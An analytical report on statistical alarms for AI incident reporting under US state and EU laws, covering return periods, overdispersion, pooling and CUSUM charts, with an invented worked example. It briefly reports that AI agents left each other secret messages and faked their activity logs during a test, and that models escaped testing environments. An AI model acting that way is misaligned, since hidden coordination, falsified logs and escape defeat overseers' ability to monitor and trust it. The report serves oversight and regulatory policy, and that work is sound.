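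The federal order provides no mileage for an offset because companies do not have to report how many vehicles they operate or how far these travel. In May 2026, NHTSA declined to add a mileage requirement. It describes the order as an "early-warning mechanism" that it did not design for comparing technologies on equal terms. The counts are also incomplete. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department Keeps in Place Vital Car Crash Reporting Program* (2025) criticises the amendment to the order for not meaningfully addressing underreporting by companies.

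California has since changed its rules too. Under California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026), companies have had to follow the federal order's criteria for collision reports since 28 April 2026. They must also report test mileage every month and the mileage of cars in regular service every quarter. The monthly reports give an alarm an up-to-date offset for test cars, but its collision baseline has to start again because the criteria changed.

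## Mandatory reporting laws: alarms with almost no history

California's driverless-car rules brought in more than a hundred collision reports a year. The newer laws on serious incidents at AI developers may bring in only a handful, and none of the regulators appears to have released a count. An alarm based on reports under the newer laws would have a very short baseline, possibly with no reports in it.

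| Law | Who reports, and to whom | What counts | Deadline | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | Developers of frontier models, to the Office of Emergency Services | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days | A yearly anonymised summary, from 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Developers of frontier models, to the Department of Financial Services | California's definition | 72 hours | A yearly report on AI safety risks |
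| Illinois's SB 315, from 1 January 2027 | Developers of frontier models, to the emergency management agency and the attorney general | Close to California's definition | 72 hours | Redacted audit reports |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, to the EU AI Office | "Serious incidents" | Without undue delay | Nothing required |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems, to national authorities | "Serious incidents" | 2, 10 or 15 days | Nothing required |

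The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm. This means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
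- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Evaluations designed to elicit such behavior don't count.

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. Every frontier developer must report, but the law's fines apply only to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so smaller developers may report less reliably.

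New York adopted California's definition in March 2026 but kept its own 72-hour deadline, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The law firm Davis Polk notes that the duty to report covers all frontier developers in New York too. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* mentions the yearly report, but it describes the act as it stood before the March amendment. In Illinois, the 72 hours begin once a developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident occurred, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

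The EU's threshold is lower in one respect, because serious harm to one person's health is enough. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* gives the Article 73 deadline as two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days otherwise. The reports go to different authorities, and Mengesha and colleagues note that nobody has a mandate to combine or publish them. Under the act's original timetable, Article 55 applied from 2 August 2025 and Article 73 from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules for high-risk systems, which could leave Article 73 with few reports at first.

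The deadlines also affect how complete a recent count is. If every developer used the full 15 days, California's count on the last day of a month would lack about half of the incidents discovered that month. Under a 72-hour deadline, it would lack about a tenth. Neither deadline limits how long an incident can go undiscovered.

### The Hugging Face breach and the threshold

At a legislative hearing on 10 August 2026, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services said that the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, describes the hearing for the news site Mission Local. OpenAI did notify EU authorities, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. The same breach could therefore add one to an EU count and nothing to California's. (The notification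 doesn't prove that EU law required it, since a company can notify a regulator as a precaution.)

Three of California's four categories require actual harm, and nobody is known to have been hurt. The fourth, deception, is harder to rule out. Investigators from the research nonprofit METR found that OpenAI's agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test, but that is not obviously an evaluation "designed to elicit" deception. Whether their behavior showed a materially higher catastrophic risk is also a matter of judgement. A count under this law can therefore change because officials or companies read the same definition differently.

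The wording may soon change as well. GovAI recommends that reporting laws include near misses and incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. A November proposal would expand incident reporting (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has pledged to move quickly on legislation in January (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026).

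The governor's announcement mentions dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped testing environments and exploited vulnerabilities elsewhere. Suppose there are 24 of these a year and none meets the current threshold. A law that included them would raise the expected count from zero to two a month, even though AI systems were no more dangerous. The state could continue the old series by recording whether each new report would have qualified under the old definition. An alarm could then use the old series until the new one is long enough.

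The set of companies can change too. As computing becomes cheaper, more developers will pass the 10²⁶ threshold. California's Department of Technology must also recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer.

### A ten-year level from twelve months

A month has a 1 in 120 chance of reaching the ten-year return level, so a 12-month record has only about a 10 percent chance of containing such a month. Otherwise, the analyst has to estimate the level by extrapolating from lower counts. Twelve months are also too few to fit a generalized Pareto distribution.

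Assuming a distribution makes the calculation possible, but the choice of distribution largely determines the answer. Suppose developers report 12 incidents in the first year, an average of one a month. Under a Poisson distribution, the lowest monthly count with a return period of at least ten years is 5. Under a negative binomial distribution with the same average and three times the variance, it is 9. Twelve monthly counts give only a rough idea of the variance, so an analyst would have trouble choosing a level from 5 to 9.

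The average is uncertain too. With twelve reports in a year, the 95 percent interval for the true average runs from about 0.5 to 1.75 a month, and the Poisson level ranges from 4 to 7 across that interval. All of this also assumes that the chances stay the same for ten years, which is hard to believe of an industry whose products change every few months.

### What zero reports mean

California's first summary could well show no incidents at all. If reports arrive independently at a constant average rate, the chance of none in n months is e^(−rate × n). This chance falls to 5 percent when the rate is about 3/n per month. Statisticians therefore use 3/n as the highest rate still reasonably compatible with no reports, a shortcut called the rule of three.

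| Months without a report | Highest compatible rate per month | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.5 | 6 |
| 12 | 0.25 | 3 |
| 36 | 0.083 | 1 |
| 360 | 0.0083 | 0.1 |

A year without reports is compatible with an average rate of three incidents a year. It would take 30 years without reports to support the claim that such incidents happen less than once a decade.

Suppose the first report arrives in month 13. At the highest rate compatible with the twelve months without reports, a month with at least one report has a return period of about four and a half months. At lower rates the return period could be centuries, and the data don't show which rate is right. The first report therefore deserves attention for the incident it describes rather than its return period.

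The rule also limits only the rate of reports. If developers report half of the qualifying incidents, a year without reports is compatible with six incidents. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. A zero in the first summary could therefore mean that no incidents occurred, or that companies failed to notice or report them.

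### Priors and pooling

One way to get more from a short record is to start with a prior, an estimate made before seeing the data. The analyst also decides how many years of data the prior is worth. The combined estimate is then

rate per year = (prior reports + observed reports) / (prior years + observed years)

Suppose an analyst expects two reports a year and gives that expectation the weight of one year of data. After a year with no reports, the estimate is (2 + 0)/(1 + 1), or one a year. Under the standard version of this model, which also allows for uncertainty in the rate, the chance of four or more reports in the next year is about 4.5 percent. If a second analyst starts by expecting ten reports a year, with the same weight, the estimate after the same year is five a year and the chance of four or more is 68 percent. Because the prior can determine whether four reports look unusual,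 a regulator using one should publish it before the reports arrive and show how the alarm behaves under alternatives.

Pooling uses data from several companies or categories to estimate a shared rate. If five developers each go 12 months without a report, their combined record is 60 company-months without one, and the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.6 reports a year per company instead of three. This assumes that all five have the same rate. If one company runs most of the agents and causes most of the incidents, its rate could still be close to three a year. Pooling also doesn't lower the bound for all five companies together, because five times 0.6 is three.

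Partial pooling combines each company's record with the group average, which serves as the prior. If the average is one report a year and is weighted as two years of data, a company with four reports in its first year gets an estimate of (2 + 4)/(2 + 1), or two a year. As its record grows, the group average matters less. Companies should still be similar enough for the average to be informative, and a measure of exposure such as agent hours would make them more comparable.

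Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that Illinois closely follows the definitions and thresholds in California and New York, which makes pooling reports across the three states attractive. An analyst has to match the reports by incident before combining them, because largely the same companies would report to all three states. One incident could produce three reports, which would triple the count without adding information. Matching is difficult if the states remove the details.

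### Charts of the time between incidents

When most months have no incidents, a monthly count discards useful information about timing. For example, it groups incidents on 1 and 31 July but separates incidents on 30 July and 2 August, which are only three days apart. A time-between-events chart keeps this information by plotting the number of days from each incident to the next. Hospitals use these charts for rare infections.

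A single gap is weak evidence. If incidents occur independently, on average every 120 days, 1 percent of gaps are shorter than about 29 hours. Even if incidents became three times as frequent, only about 3 percent of gaps would be that short. It works better to measure the time taken by several incidents. The chance that three more incidents follow a given one within t days, when the average gap is m, is

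1 − e^(−t/m) × [1 + t/m + (t/m)²/2]

Suppose the average gap between incidents, m, is 120 days, and incidents occur on 10 February, 3 July, 21 July, 16 August and 9 September. The gaps are 143, 18, 26 and 24 days. The last three incidents came within 68 days of the one on 3 July. The chance that three more incidents follow an incident that quickly is 2 percent, so a cluster this tight should occur about once every 120/0.02 = 6,000 days, or 16 years. An alarm with a ten-year return period, which rings when three more incidents follow within 83 days, would go off on 9 September.

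A monthly alarm with the same return period would not go off, because it needs three incidents in a calendar month and the busiest month, July, had two. The analyst has to choose the number of incidents in advance, since trying many numbers and reporting the tightest cluster would produce more false alarms.

The chart can also flag unusually long gaps. If reports arrive 120 days apart on average, the chance of a year without one is about 5 percent. Such a gap could mean that fewer incidents are happening or that companies have stopped reporting them.

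But the chart still needs a baseline. If the average of 120 days comes from three incidents in a single year, the 95 percent interval for the true average runs from about 42 to 590 days. If the true average is 42 days, the summer cluster had about a 22 percent chance of occurring and is unremarkable. Late discoveries also change the chart, because each newly found incident splits an old gap in two. SB 53 requires the reporting form to include the date of the incident, so California could redraw the chart after each discovery.

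### The first months of a law

When a law takes effect, developers have to work out what it covers and may search their records for cases. Suppose they normally have one reportable incident a month, but in January 2027 they also discover and report six from the previous year. Under a Poisson distribution with an average of one, a month with seven reports has a return period of about 1,000 years. Counting incidents by the date they occurred would remove this spike.

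It would not remove the opposite problem, which is too few reports at the start. If developers report 30 percent of qualifying incidents in the first half-year and 90 percent later, the count triples even if harm stays the same. Matias and Zhang argue that the RAISE Act gives some actors reasons to avoid reporting and that no standards exist for reporting AI incidents, so it is plausible that reporting would improve gradually.

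New York and Illinois should therefore each start a new series in January 2027 instead of continuing California's or a count from press coverage. The first six months could be a trial period excluded from the permanent baseline. California will need to restart its series again if its definition changes. Officials who receive three reports a year can read every one, so an alarm would only help them judge whether reports are coming faster than before.

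### What outsiders would need

When archived in August 2026, the state's page for the first California summary, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, showed a due date of 1 January 2027 and no filing. Cal OES's page with the reporting portal, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, gives no counts either.

Even when the summaries appear, they may not suit an alarm. Under SB 53, each summary must contain anonymised, aggregated information about incidents the office has reviewed since the previous one. The office must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public. The totals would therefore depend on how fast the staff worked and which public reports they picked, much as counts from the AI Incident Database depend on its editors. At one total a year, a baseline of ten counts would take ten years to collect.

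Outsiders could run a useful alarm if regulators published:

- the number of incidents per month, including zeros, by both date of occurrence and date of report;
- the category of each incident and the version of the definition it met;
- a permanent code for each developer, so that readers can see whether one company sent most of the reports;
- the number of developers covered and some measure of exposure;
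- any duplicates, corrections and withdrawals.

There are good reasons to keep the reports themselves confidential. The California Legislature says that publishing them could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. For example, a description of how a model escaped could help somebody repeat the attack before others had fixed the same weakness. Companies may also report sooner and more candidly if they don't expect headlines or lawsuits, which is why GovAI suggests piloting safe harbors that protect those who report.

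The case for disclosure is that outsiders otherwise can't check whether the system works. GovAI notes that the public learned of the recent incidents only through independent research and disclosures by AI firms, hacked companies and government evaluators. California's reports are exempt from public records requests. According to CalMatters (2025), even the copies shared with legislators and the governor may omit material that companies call trade secrets. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, describes the law's purpose as generating evidence for later policy and warns that early decisions, such as how to sort incident information, will shape practice for years.

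These arguments conflict more over descriptions than over counts. A monthly count is of almost no use to an attacker, but it can identify a company when only a few developers report, especially if it comes with a category and a developer code. Regulators could publish totals after a three-month delay and give the details only to vetted researchers. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) proposes a similar division, in which governments and other developers receive safety-critical information and independent experts receive the key parts. A regulator could also run the alarm on the full data, publish its rule in advance and announce each alarm.

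## An alarm adapted to incident reports, worked through

A category that usually receives ten entries a month may receive 25 because of a cluster of harm or a change in reporting. The two invented months below each have 25 entries, but after the same repairs, only one is still unusual enough to review.

The alarm is built from published parts. The data are invented because Abraham and colleagues show their monthly series only as charts, which are too coarse for exact calculation.

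### The procedure

1. Merge all reports of the same incident, so that each incident counts once.
2. Assign each incident to the month in which it happened.
3. Estimate what share of the month's incidents the database already holds, and lower the expected count to match.
4. Scale the expected count to the month's exposure.
5. Adjust it for attention, using the previous month's news about other AI subjects.
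6. Set aside incidents that are in the database only because of a new reporting rule, and start a separate series for them.
7. Compute the chance of a count at least this large, using a distribution that allows for overdispersion.
8. Divide 1 by that chance to get the return period. If it is 120 months or more, send the month to a reviewer.

Steps 3 to 5 combine into one formula:

expected count = share recorded × exposure × past incidents per unit of exposure × attention factor

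### An invented category

Suppose a database collects reports of chatbots giving dangerous medical advice, and somebody publishes the number of health conversations people have with chatbots. The baseline covers two years.

| Quarter | Conversations per month (millions) | Incidents in each month |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1, first | 60 | 3, 10, 5 |
| Year 1, second | 70 | 8, 2, 11 |
| Year 1, third | 80 | 13, 5, 6 |
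| Year 1, fourth | 90 | 4, 15, 8 |
| Year 2, first | 105 | 7, 17, 8 |
| Year 2, second | 120 | 19, 9, 8 |
| Year 2, third | 135 | 12, 21, 8 |
| Year 2, fourth | 140 | 8, 13, 20 |

There were 90 incidents in 900 million conversations in the first year and 150 in 1,500 million in the second, which makes 240 in 2,400 million, or 0.1 per million. A Poisson regression with exposure as an offset and no other terms gives exactly this rate. The rate is the same in both years, so a trend term would not improve the fit.

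With real data, a trend term can hide a rise in harm. If harm per conversation rose 3 percent a month, it would double in two years, but a model fitted with that trend would count the whole rise as expected. The deepfake model by Abraham and colleagues includes linear and quadratic time terms, so it counts part of any acceleration as normal. This may be another reason no month crossed their outbreak line. An analyst who includes a trend in the rate should report it to the reviewer separately, because a steady rise in harm per use is itself a finding.

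In January and February of year 3, people have 160 million health conversations a month. The analyst runs the alarm on the last day of each month, when the database holds on average half of that month's incidents.

In January, the database receives 110 reports about 25 newly entered incidents. An editor has been searching for old cases, and only 12 of the 25 happened in January. Two of the 12 are in the database only because a new law required a company to disclose them.

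In February, 50 reports come in about another 25 incidents. Of these incidents, 22 happened in February and three in January. One of the 22 comes from the new law.

### The verdict after each repair

Each row of the table adds one repair to those in the rows above it. The first row assumes an average of 44 reports a month, or ten incidents at the AI Incident Database's ratio of 4.4 reports per incident. All rows except the last use a Poisson distribution.

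| Repair added | Expected | January: count and return period | February: count and return period |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44 | 110: over a trillion years, alarm | 50: 5 months |
| Merged reports | 10 | 25: nearly 1,800 years, alarm | 25: nearly 1,800 years, alarm |
| Event dates | 10 | 12: 3 months | 22: 119 years, alarm |
| Delay | 5 | 12: 15 years, alarm | 22: 5 million years, alarm |
| Exposure | 8 | 12: 9 months | 22: 2,500 years, alarm |
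| Attention | 9 | 12: 5 months | 22: 480 years, alarm |
| Rule change | 9 | 10: 2 months | 21: 190 years, alarm |
| Overdispersion | 9 | 10: 2 months | 21: 19 years, alarm |

An alarm on raw reports would have picked the wrong month. January's incidents were widely covered, while February's got only two reports each.

The verdict for January changes three times. The delay correction brings the alarm back because it halves an expected count that is still based on earlier years, when use was lower. Making half of the repairs can therefore be worse than making a quarter of them, and an analyst who lacks exposure data should be wary of correcting for delay alone.

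The attention factor of 1.125 stands for an estimate from past months that heavy AI news raises the recorded share of incidents by an eighth. Real estimates are much less certain. In the deepfake study, a rise of one standard deviation in searches was associated with 88 percent more incidents, but the result was not statistically significant (p = 0.121), and its 95 percent interval runs from a fall of about 15 percent to a fourfold rise. If the 88 percent increase applied to February, the expected count would be 15, and a count of 21 would have a return period of about eight months. With no attention adjustment, the return period would be 46 years. The reviewer should see the result with and without the adjustment.

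The baseline rate is uncertain too. When it is estimated from 240 incidents whose counts have twice the variance of a Poisson distribution, the 95 percent interval runs from roughly 16 percent below the estimate to 20 percent above. Rates in that interval give February a return period of 5 to 76 years. The data therefore support saying only that February was unusual and that a month like it probably occurs less than once in five years.

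The reviewer then reads the 21 February incidents. If most of them involve one product after an update, the update is a likely cause of the cluster. If one fact-checking site supplied most of them, the alarm probably reflects a new source of reports that the model didn't account for.

### How much variation to allow

The adjustment in the last row of the table shortened February's return period tenfold. In the baseline, the variance of the monthly counts is 2.8 times their average, partly because use was growing. The ratio falls to 2.0 when each month's count is measured against its own expected count. It falls further, to 1.5, for counts taken at the end of the month, because each incident has only an even chance of being in the database by then, and leaving out incidents at random breaks up clusters.

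The assumed ratio of variance to average has a large effect on the alarm level. For an expected count of ten, the lowest count with a return period of at least 120 months is:

| Variance divided by average | Alarm level |
|---|---|
| 1 (Poisson) | 19 |
| 1.2 | 20 |
| 2 | 24 |
| 12 | 53 |

Abraham and colleagues report ratios of 12 to 14 for both driverless cars and deepfakes. With a ratio of 12, a month could have five times the usual number of incidents without setting off the alarm. But when they count driverless-car incidents by event date, the ratio is only 1.2, which they note is much lower than in an analysis by report date. For deepfakes, the ratio is 1.85 once a Poisson model accounts for exposure, trend and attention.

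Multiple reports of the same incident could produce the high ratios on their own. Driverless-car incidents average 7.5 reports each. If the number of reports per incident followed a geometric distribution, in which most incidents get a few reports and some get dozens, monthly report counts would have a variance 14 times their mean, even if monthly incident counts followed a Poisson distribution. The first two repairs may therefore remove much of the overdispersion in AI incident data.

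An analyst should also choose the overdispersion to suit the alarm. In their deepfake model, Abraham and colleagues set it at three times the best-fitting value because the best-fitting value left too little movement for their changepoint search. At an expected count of ten, that choice would raise the 120-month alarm level from 38 to about 62.

### Return periods when the chances change

February's return period of 19 years assumes that conditions stay as they were in February, although nobody expects chatbot use to stay constant that long. *Changes in the distribution of observed annual maximum temperatures in Europe* (2021) similarly calculates each year's return level for heat as if the climate had stopped changing in that year.

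The main alternative defines the return period as an expected waiting time. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the chances of reaching a fixed level in each coming month, the expected wait in months is

1 + (1 − p₁) + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) + …

where each term is the chance that the wait lasts at least that long. *Modeling space-time trends and dependence in extreme precipitations of Burkina Faso* (2021) uses this definition alongside another, in which the return period is the time over which one exceedance is expected. The two usually differ once the chances change.

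Suppose the chance of reaching a fixed level is 1 in 120 this month and grows by 3.5 percent each month. The return period is 120 months if it is calculated as though today's conditions will not change, about 39 months if it is defined as the expected wait, and about 47 months if it is defined as the time in which one exceedance is expected. All three figures come from the same forecast, so an alarm labelled "ten-year event" would mislead people if the definition were not given.

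Researchers who study storms and waves have made this objection too. *Hurricane Simulation and Nonstationary Extremal Analysis for a Changing Climate* (2021) says that terms like return level "no longer make physical sense" when the chances vary over time. *Convex Environmental Contours for Non-Stationary Processes* (2023), on the loads that structures must withstand, adds that an expected wait can be infinite even when an event is fairly likely. If the 1 in 120 chance shrank by 3.5 percent a month instead of growing, the chance of ever reaching the level would be about one in five. The expected wait would then be infinite, which is no help in judging the risk over the next few years.

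That paper considers limiting the chance of failure within a fixed period instead. With the growing chance above, the figure is 12 percent over the next 12 months, compared with just under 10 percent if nothing changed. A regulator planning staff or budgets should use a figure like this, because it covers a stated period and requires a forecast of only one year.

The objection has less force against the alarm itself. The alarm's level changes with the expected count, so the chance of a false alarm stays near 1 in 120 every month even as use grows, and all three definitions give about the same answer. "Return period" then describes how often false alarms occur, not how long it will be until another month with 21 incidents.

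### High months that come in runs

Even if the probability of a high count is right for each month, high counts may cluster in time. In extreme value theory, the extremal index, θ, measures this clustering on a scale from 0 to 1. High values come in groups of 1/θ on average, so an index of 1 means they come singly.

Zhan, Xu and Xu (2016), in *Predicting Cyber Attack Rates with Extreme Values*, estimated the index for attacks on a honeypot, a set of decoy computers that attract hackers. They counted attacks per hour in five periods of 18 to 80 days. In one period the index was 0.60, so hours with extreme attack rates came in groups of about 1.7 on average. In another it was 0.33, which means groups of about three. A stationary model did not fit the other three periods, which were shorter than these two. Zhan and colleagues suspect that stationary behavior may not appear in less than about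 50 days of their data.

Suppose monthly AI incident counts had an index of 0.33. Counts would still reach a 120-month level once in 120 months on average, but the months that reached it would come in groups of three, with about 30 years between groups. The chance of any alarm in a given year would be about 3 percent instead of 10. After one alarm, another would be likely soon afterwards and would add little new evidence.

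A practical rule is to treat consecutive alarms in the same category as one investigation. The investigation ends once the count has stayed below the level for two months. If February's alarm is followed by one in March, the reviewer adds the March incidents to the open file. Two years of monthly counts contain too few high values to estimate θ, so an analyst can only check whether months above their expected count tend to follow one another.

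### Twenty-four categories at once

A database with 24 categories and a 120-month level for each would produce, on average, 24 × 12/120 = 2.4 false alarms a year. If the categories were independent, the chance of at least one that year would be about 91 percent. Anyone told that "a once-in-ten-years month" has occurred also needs to know that the database can expect two or three such months a year.

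In practice the number would be somewhat lower, because counts are whole numbers. A category that averages half an incident a month reaches three incidents in a month about once every 70 months and four about once every 570, so its alarm has to be set at four and goes off much less often than intended.

To get only one false alarm in ten years across all the categories, each category would need an alarm level with a return period of 2,880 months, or 240 years. In the worked example, this raises the level from 20 to 26, and February would not trigger an alarm. Suppose a faulty update causes 20 extra incidents in one month, and about half reach the database by the month's end. The alarm would ring about 43 percent of the time if set at 20, and about 7 percent if set at 26. A few reviewers can investigate two or three false alarms a year, so the lower level is the better choice.

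Reviewers with more alarms than time can rank them. Enki, Garthwaite and colleagues (2016), in *Comparison of Statistical Algorithms for the Detection of Infectious Disease Outbreaks*, describe the score that English health authorities used to rank more than 2,000 infections each week:

score = (count − expected count) / (alarm limit − expected count)

A score of 1 or more prompts a closer look. February scores 1.2, based on an expected count of 9 and a limit of 19, which is the highest count that does not set off the alarm.

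Another option is to run the alarm at several levels of detail. Allévius and Höhle describe a study of rabies among foxes in the German state of Hesse, where researchers monitored 26 districts, three larger regions and the whole state. They identified the districts where an outbreak occurred in March 2000. For AI incidents, the levels could be all chatbot incidents, those involving health, and those involving one company's product. A cluster spread thinly over several categories may show up only in the total, but a cluster confined to a single product may be too small to notice there.

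### Cumulative sums and regression

The procedure judges each month separately, so it is weak against a small increase that lasts. A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up the excess over several months:

S this month = the larger of 0 and (S last month + count − expected count − k)

The allowance k keeps ordinary variation from piling up. The alarm rings when S passes a chosen level.

Suppose the expected count is ten a month and the true average rises to 14. A single-month alarm set at 19 then has a 12 percent chance of going off each month, so it takes eight or nine months on average to detect the rise. A CUSUM with k = 2 and an alarm level of nine gains two a month on average, so it goes off in about the fifth month. Under the Poisson distribution, this CUSUM gives roughly one false alarm in ten years, similar to the single-month alarm.

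CUSUMs detect more outbreaks in published comparisons, but their frequent false alarms could explain much of that advantage. In the simulations by Bédubourg and Le Strat, four CUSUM versions detected between 77 and 84 percent of outbreaks and raised false alarms in 40 to 44 percent of ordinary weeks. The negative binomial regression detected 45 percent of outbreaks and raised false alarms in 0.7 percent of ordinary weeks. The simulated outbreaks lasted about three weeks on average, and an alarm that went off at random in 44 percent of weeks would detect a three-week outbreak 82 percent of the time by chance.

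The CUSUMs did better than random alarms in individual weeks, since the standard version raised an alarm in 75 percent of outbreak weeks. Their high false-alarm rates also reflect untuned default settings, so the simulation is a reason not to use a CUSUM at its defaults, but it doesn't show that CUSUMs are worse than regression. One version took an average of 1.16 weeks to detect an outbreak, hardly faster than the improved Farrington method, which took 1.23.

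A fair comparison gives every method the same false-alarm rate. In *A simulation study comparing aberration detection algorithms for syndromic surveillance*, Jackson, Baer and colleagues (2007) added 310 simulated outbreaks to real daily counts from the Seattle area and fixed the alert rate at 1 in 100 for all six methods. In *Evaluating and implementing temporal, spatial, and spatio-temporal methods for outbreak detection*, Mathes, Lall and colleagues (2017) set the false-alarm rate at 5 percent for emergency-department data from New York City. The best method, a form of exponential smoothing, found 19 percent of the simulated outbreaks. The next two, one of them a regression, found 16 and 15 percent. The choice among these three made little difference, and all of them missed most outbreaks.

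The model of the expected count probably matters more. After allowing for other differences between the series, Bédubourg and Le Strat found that false alarms were 2.75 times as common in series with an upward trend. AI incident counts are rising steeply because use is growing, so an alarm without exposure data would probably have the same problem.

*Monitoring Count Time Series in R* describes both single-month detectors and a negative binomial CUSUM for lasting shifts. An analyst could use one model's expected counts for both the return-period alarm and the CUSUM. If each is set to give one false alarm every 240 months on average, together they will give about one every 120 months.

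### What extreme value theory still adds

In the worked example, a regression gives the expected count, a negative binomial distribution gives the chance, and the return period is the reciprocal of that chance. The example does not fit an extreme value distribution. An analyst could report "a chance of 0.44 percent" for February instead of "once in 19 years" without losing information.

The theory is useful if the negative binomial distribution has the wrong tail. The analyst can check this by pooling the categories. Two years of data on 24 categories give 576 monthly counts, and about five of them should have reached the 120-month level for their category (slightly fewer, because of the whole-number problem). If 12 did, the model's tail is too thin and its return periods are too long.

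The analyst could then rescale each count by its expected value and spread, and fit a generalized Pareto distribution to the top 5 percent. That leaves about 29 values, which is above Belzile and Davison's minimum of 20 but just short of Zhan and colleagues' rule of thumb of 30 for a reliable fit. A single category would take 50 years to produce 30 such values. The fit assumes that all 24 categories have the same kind of tail, which is doubtful when one covers viral deepfakes and another medical errors.

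An analyst could also apply the bound that Guillou and colleagues use to the rescaled counts, but it is so loose that it would work better as a cautious check than as the main calculation. For AI incidents, the alarm therefore depends mostly on the repairs and the regression, while extreme value theory provides a way to express the result and a test of the tail.

### Testing without a list of true clusters

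Nobody has an agreed list of past months in which AI harm really rose. Public health researchers face a similar problem, because real disease records don't show exactly when each outbreak began or whether a small spike was due to chance. Watkins, Eagleson and colleagues noted in *Approaches to the evaluation of outbreak detection methods* (2006) that the field had no standard framework for judging detection methods.

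Enki and colleagues found a way around this. They took up to 20 years of weekly counts for 2,304 infectious organisms and split each series into normal counts and outbreaks. They estimated the normal level with a regression and classed counts more than two standard deviations above it as outbreaks, along with neighboring weeks more than 1.5 standard deviations above it. They replaced these counts with random values near the normal level and repeated the process until no extreme values remained. They then moved the outbreaks forward by 12 months, which kept them in the same season, and added them back to the normal counts. The resulting series resemble real data but contain outbreaks at known dates.

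AI incident records are too short for this method on its own. In the invented baseline, no month is more than two standard deviations above its expected count, so there would be no outbreak to move. Real incident databases also grow so fast that an outbreak moved forward by a year would need rescaling. For now, analysts would have to add artificial clusters, as Jackson and colleagues did.

The artificial clusters should have the same reporting delays and omissions as real incidents. If a test adds 20 incidents to a month and feeds them all to the alarm at once, it will overstate how early the alarm goes off. The analyst should set each added incident's entry date using a delay drawn from past incidents, and leave some incidents out of the database entirely. The analyst can vary the cluster's size and duration, then report the detection rate for each size and duration.

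An analyst can use artificial clusters to measure what the alarm misses, and past surges with a known cause, such as the Kosovo search or Amazon's reports to the tip line, to measure false alarms. An alarm on raw counts should go off for these surges, while the repaired alarm should either stay silent or go off with the cause clearly shown. The test must use snapshots of the database from the time of each surge, because later entries and corrections would give the alarm information that nobody had then.

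In a third test, reviewers could read the incidents from every month that set off the alarm and from an equal number of randomly chosen months that did not, without knowing which are which. If they find a common cause equally often in both groups, the alarm is no better than picking months at random. The analyst should fix the attention factor, the overdispersion and the alarm level before seeing the reviewers' answers, because with only a few years of data it would be easy to adjust these settings until the alarm matched their answers.
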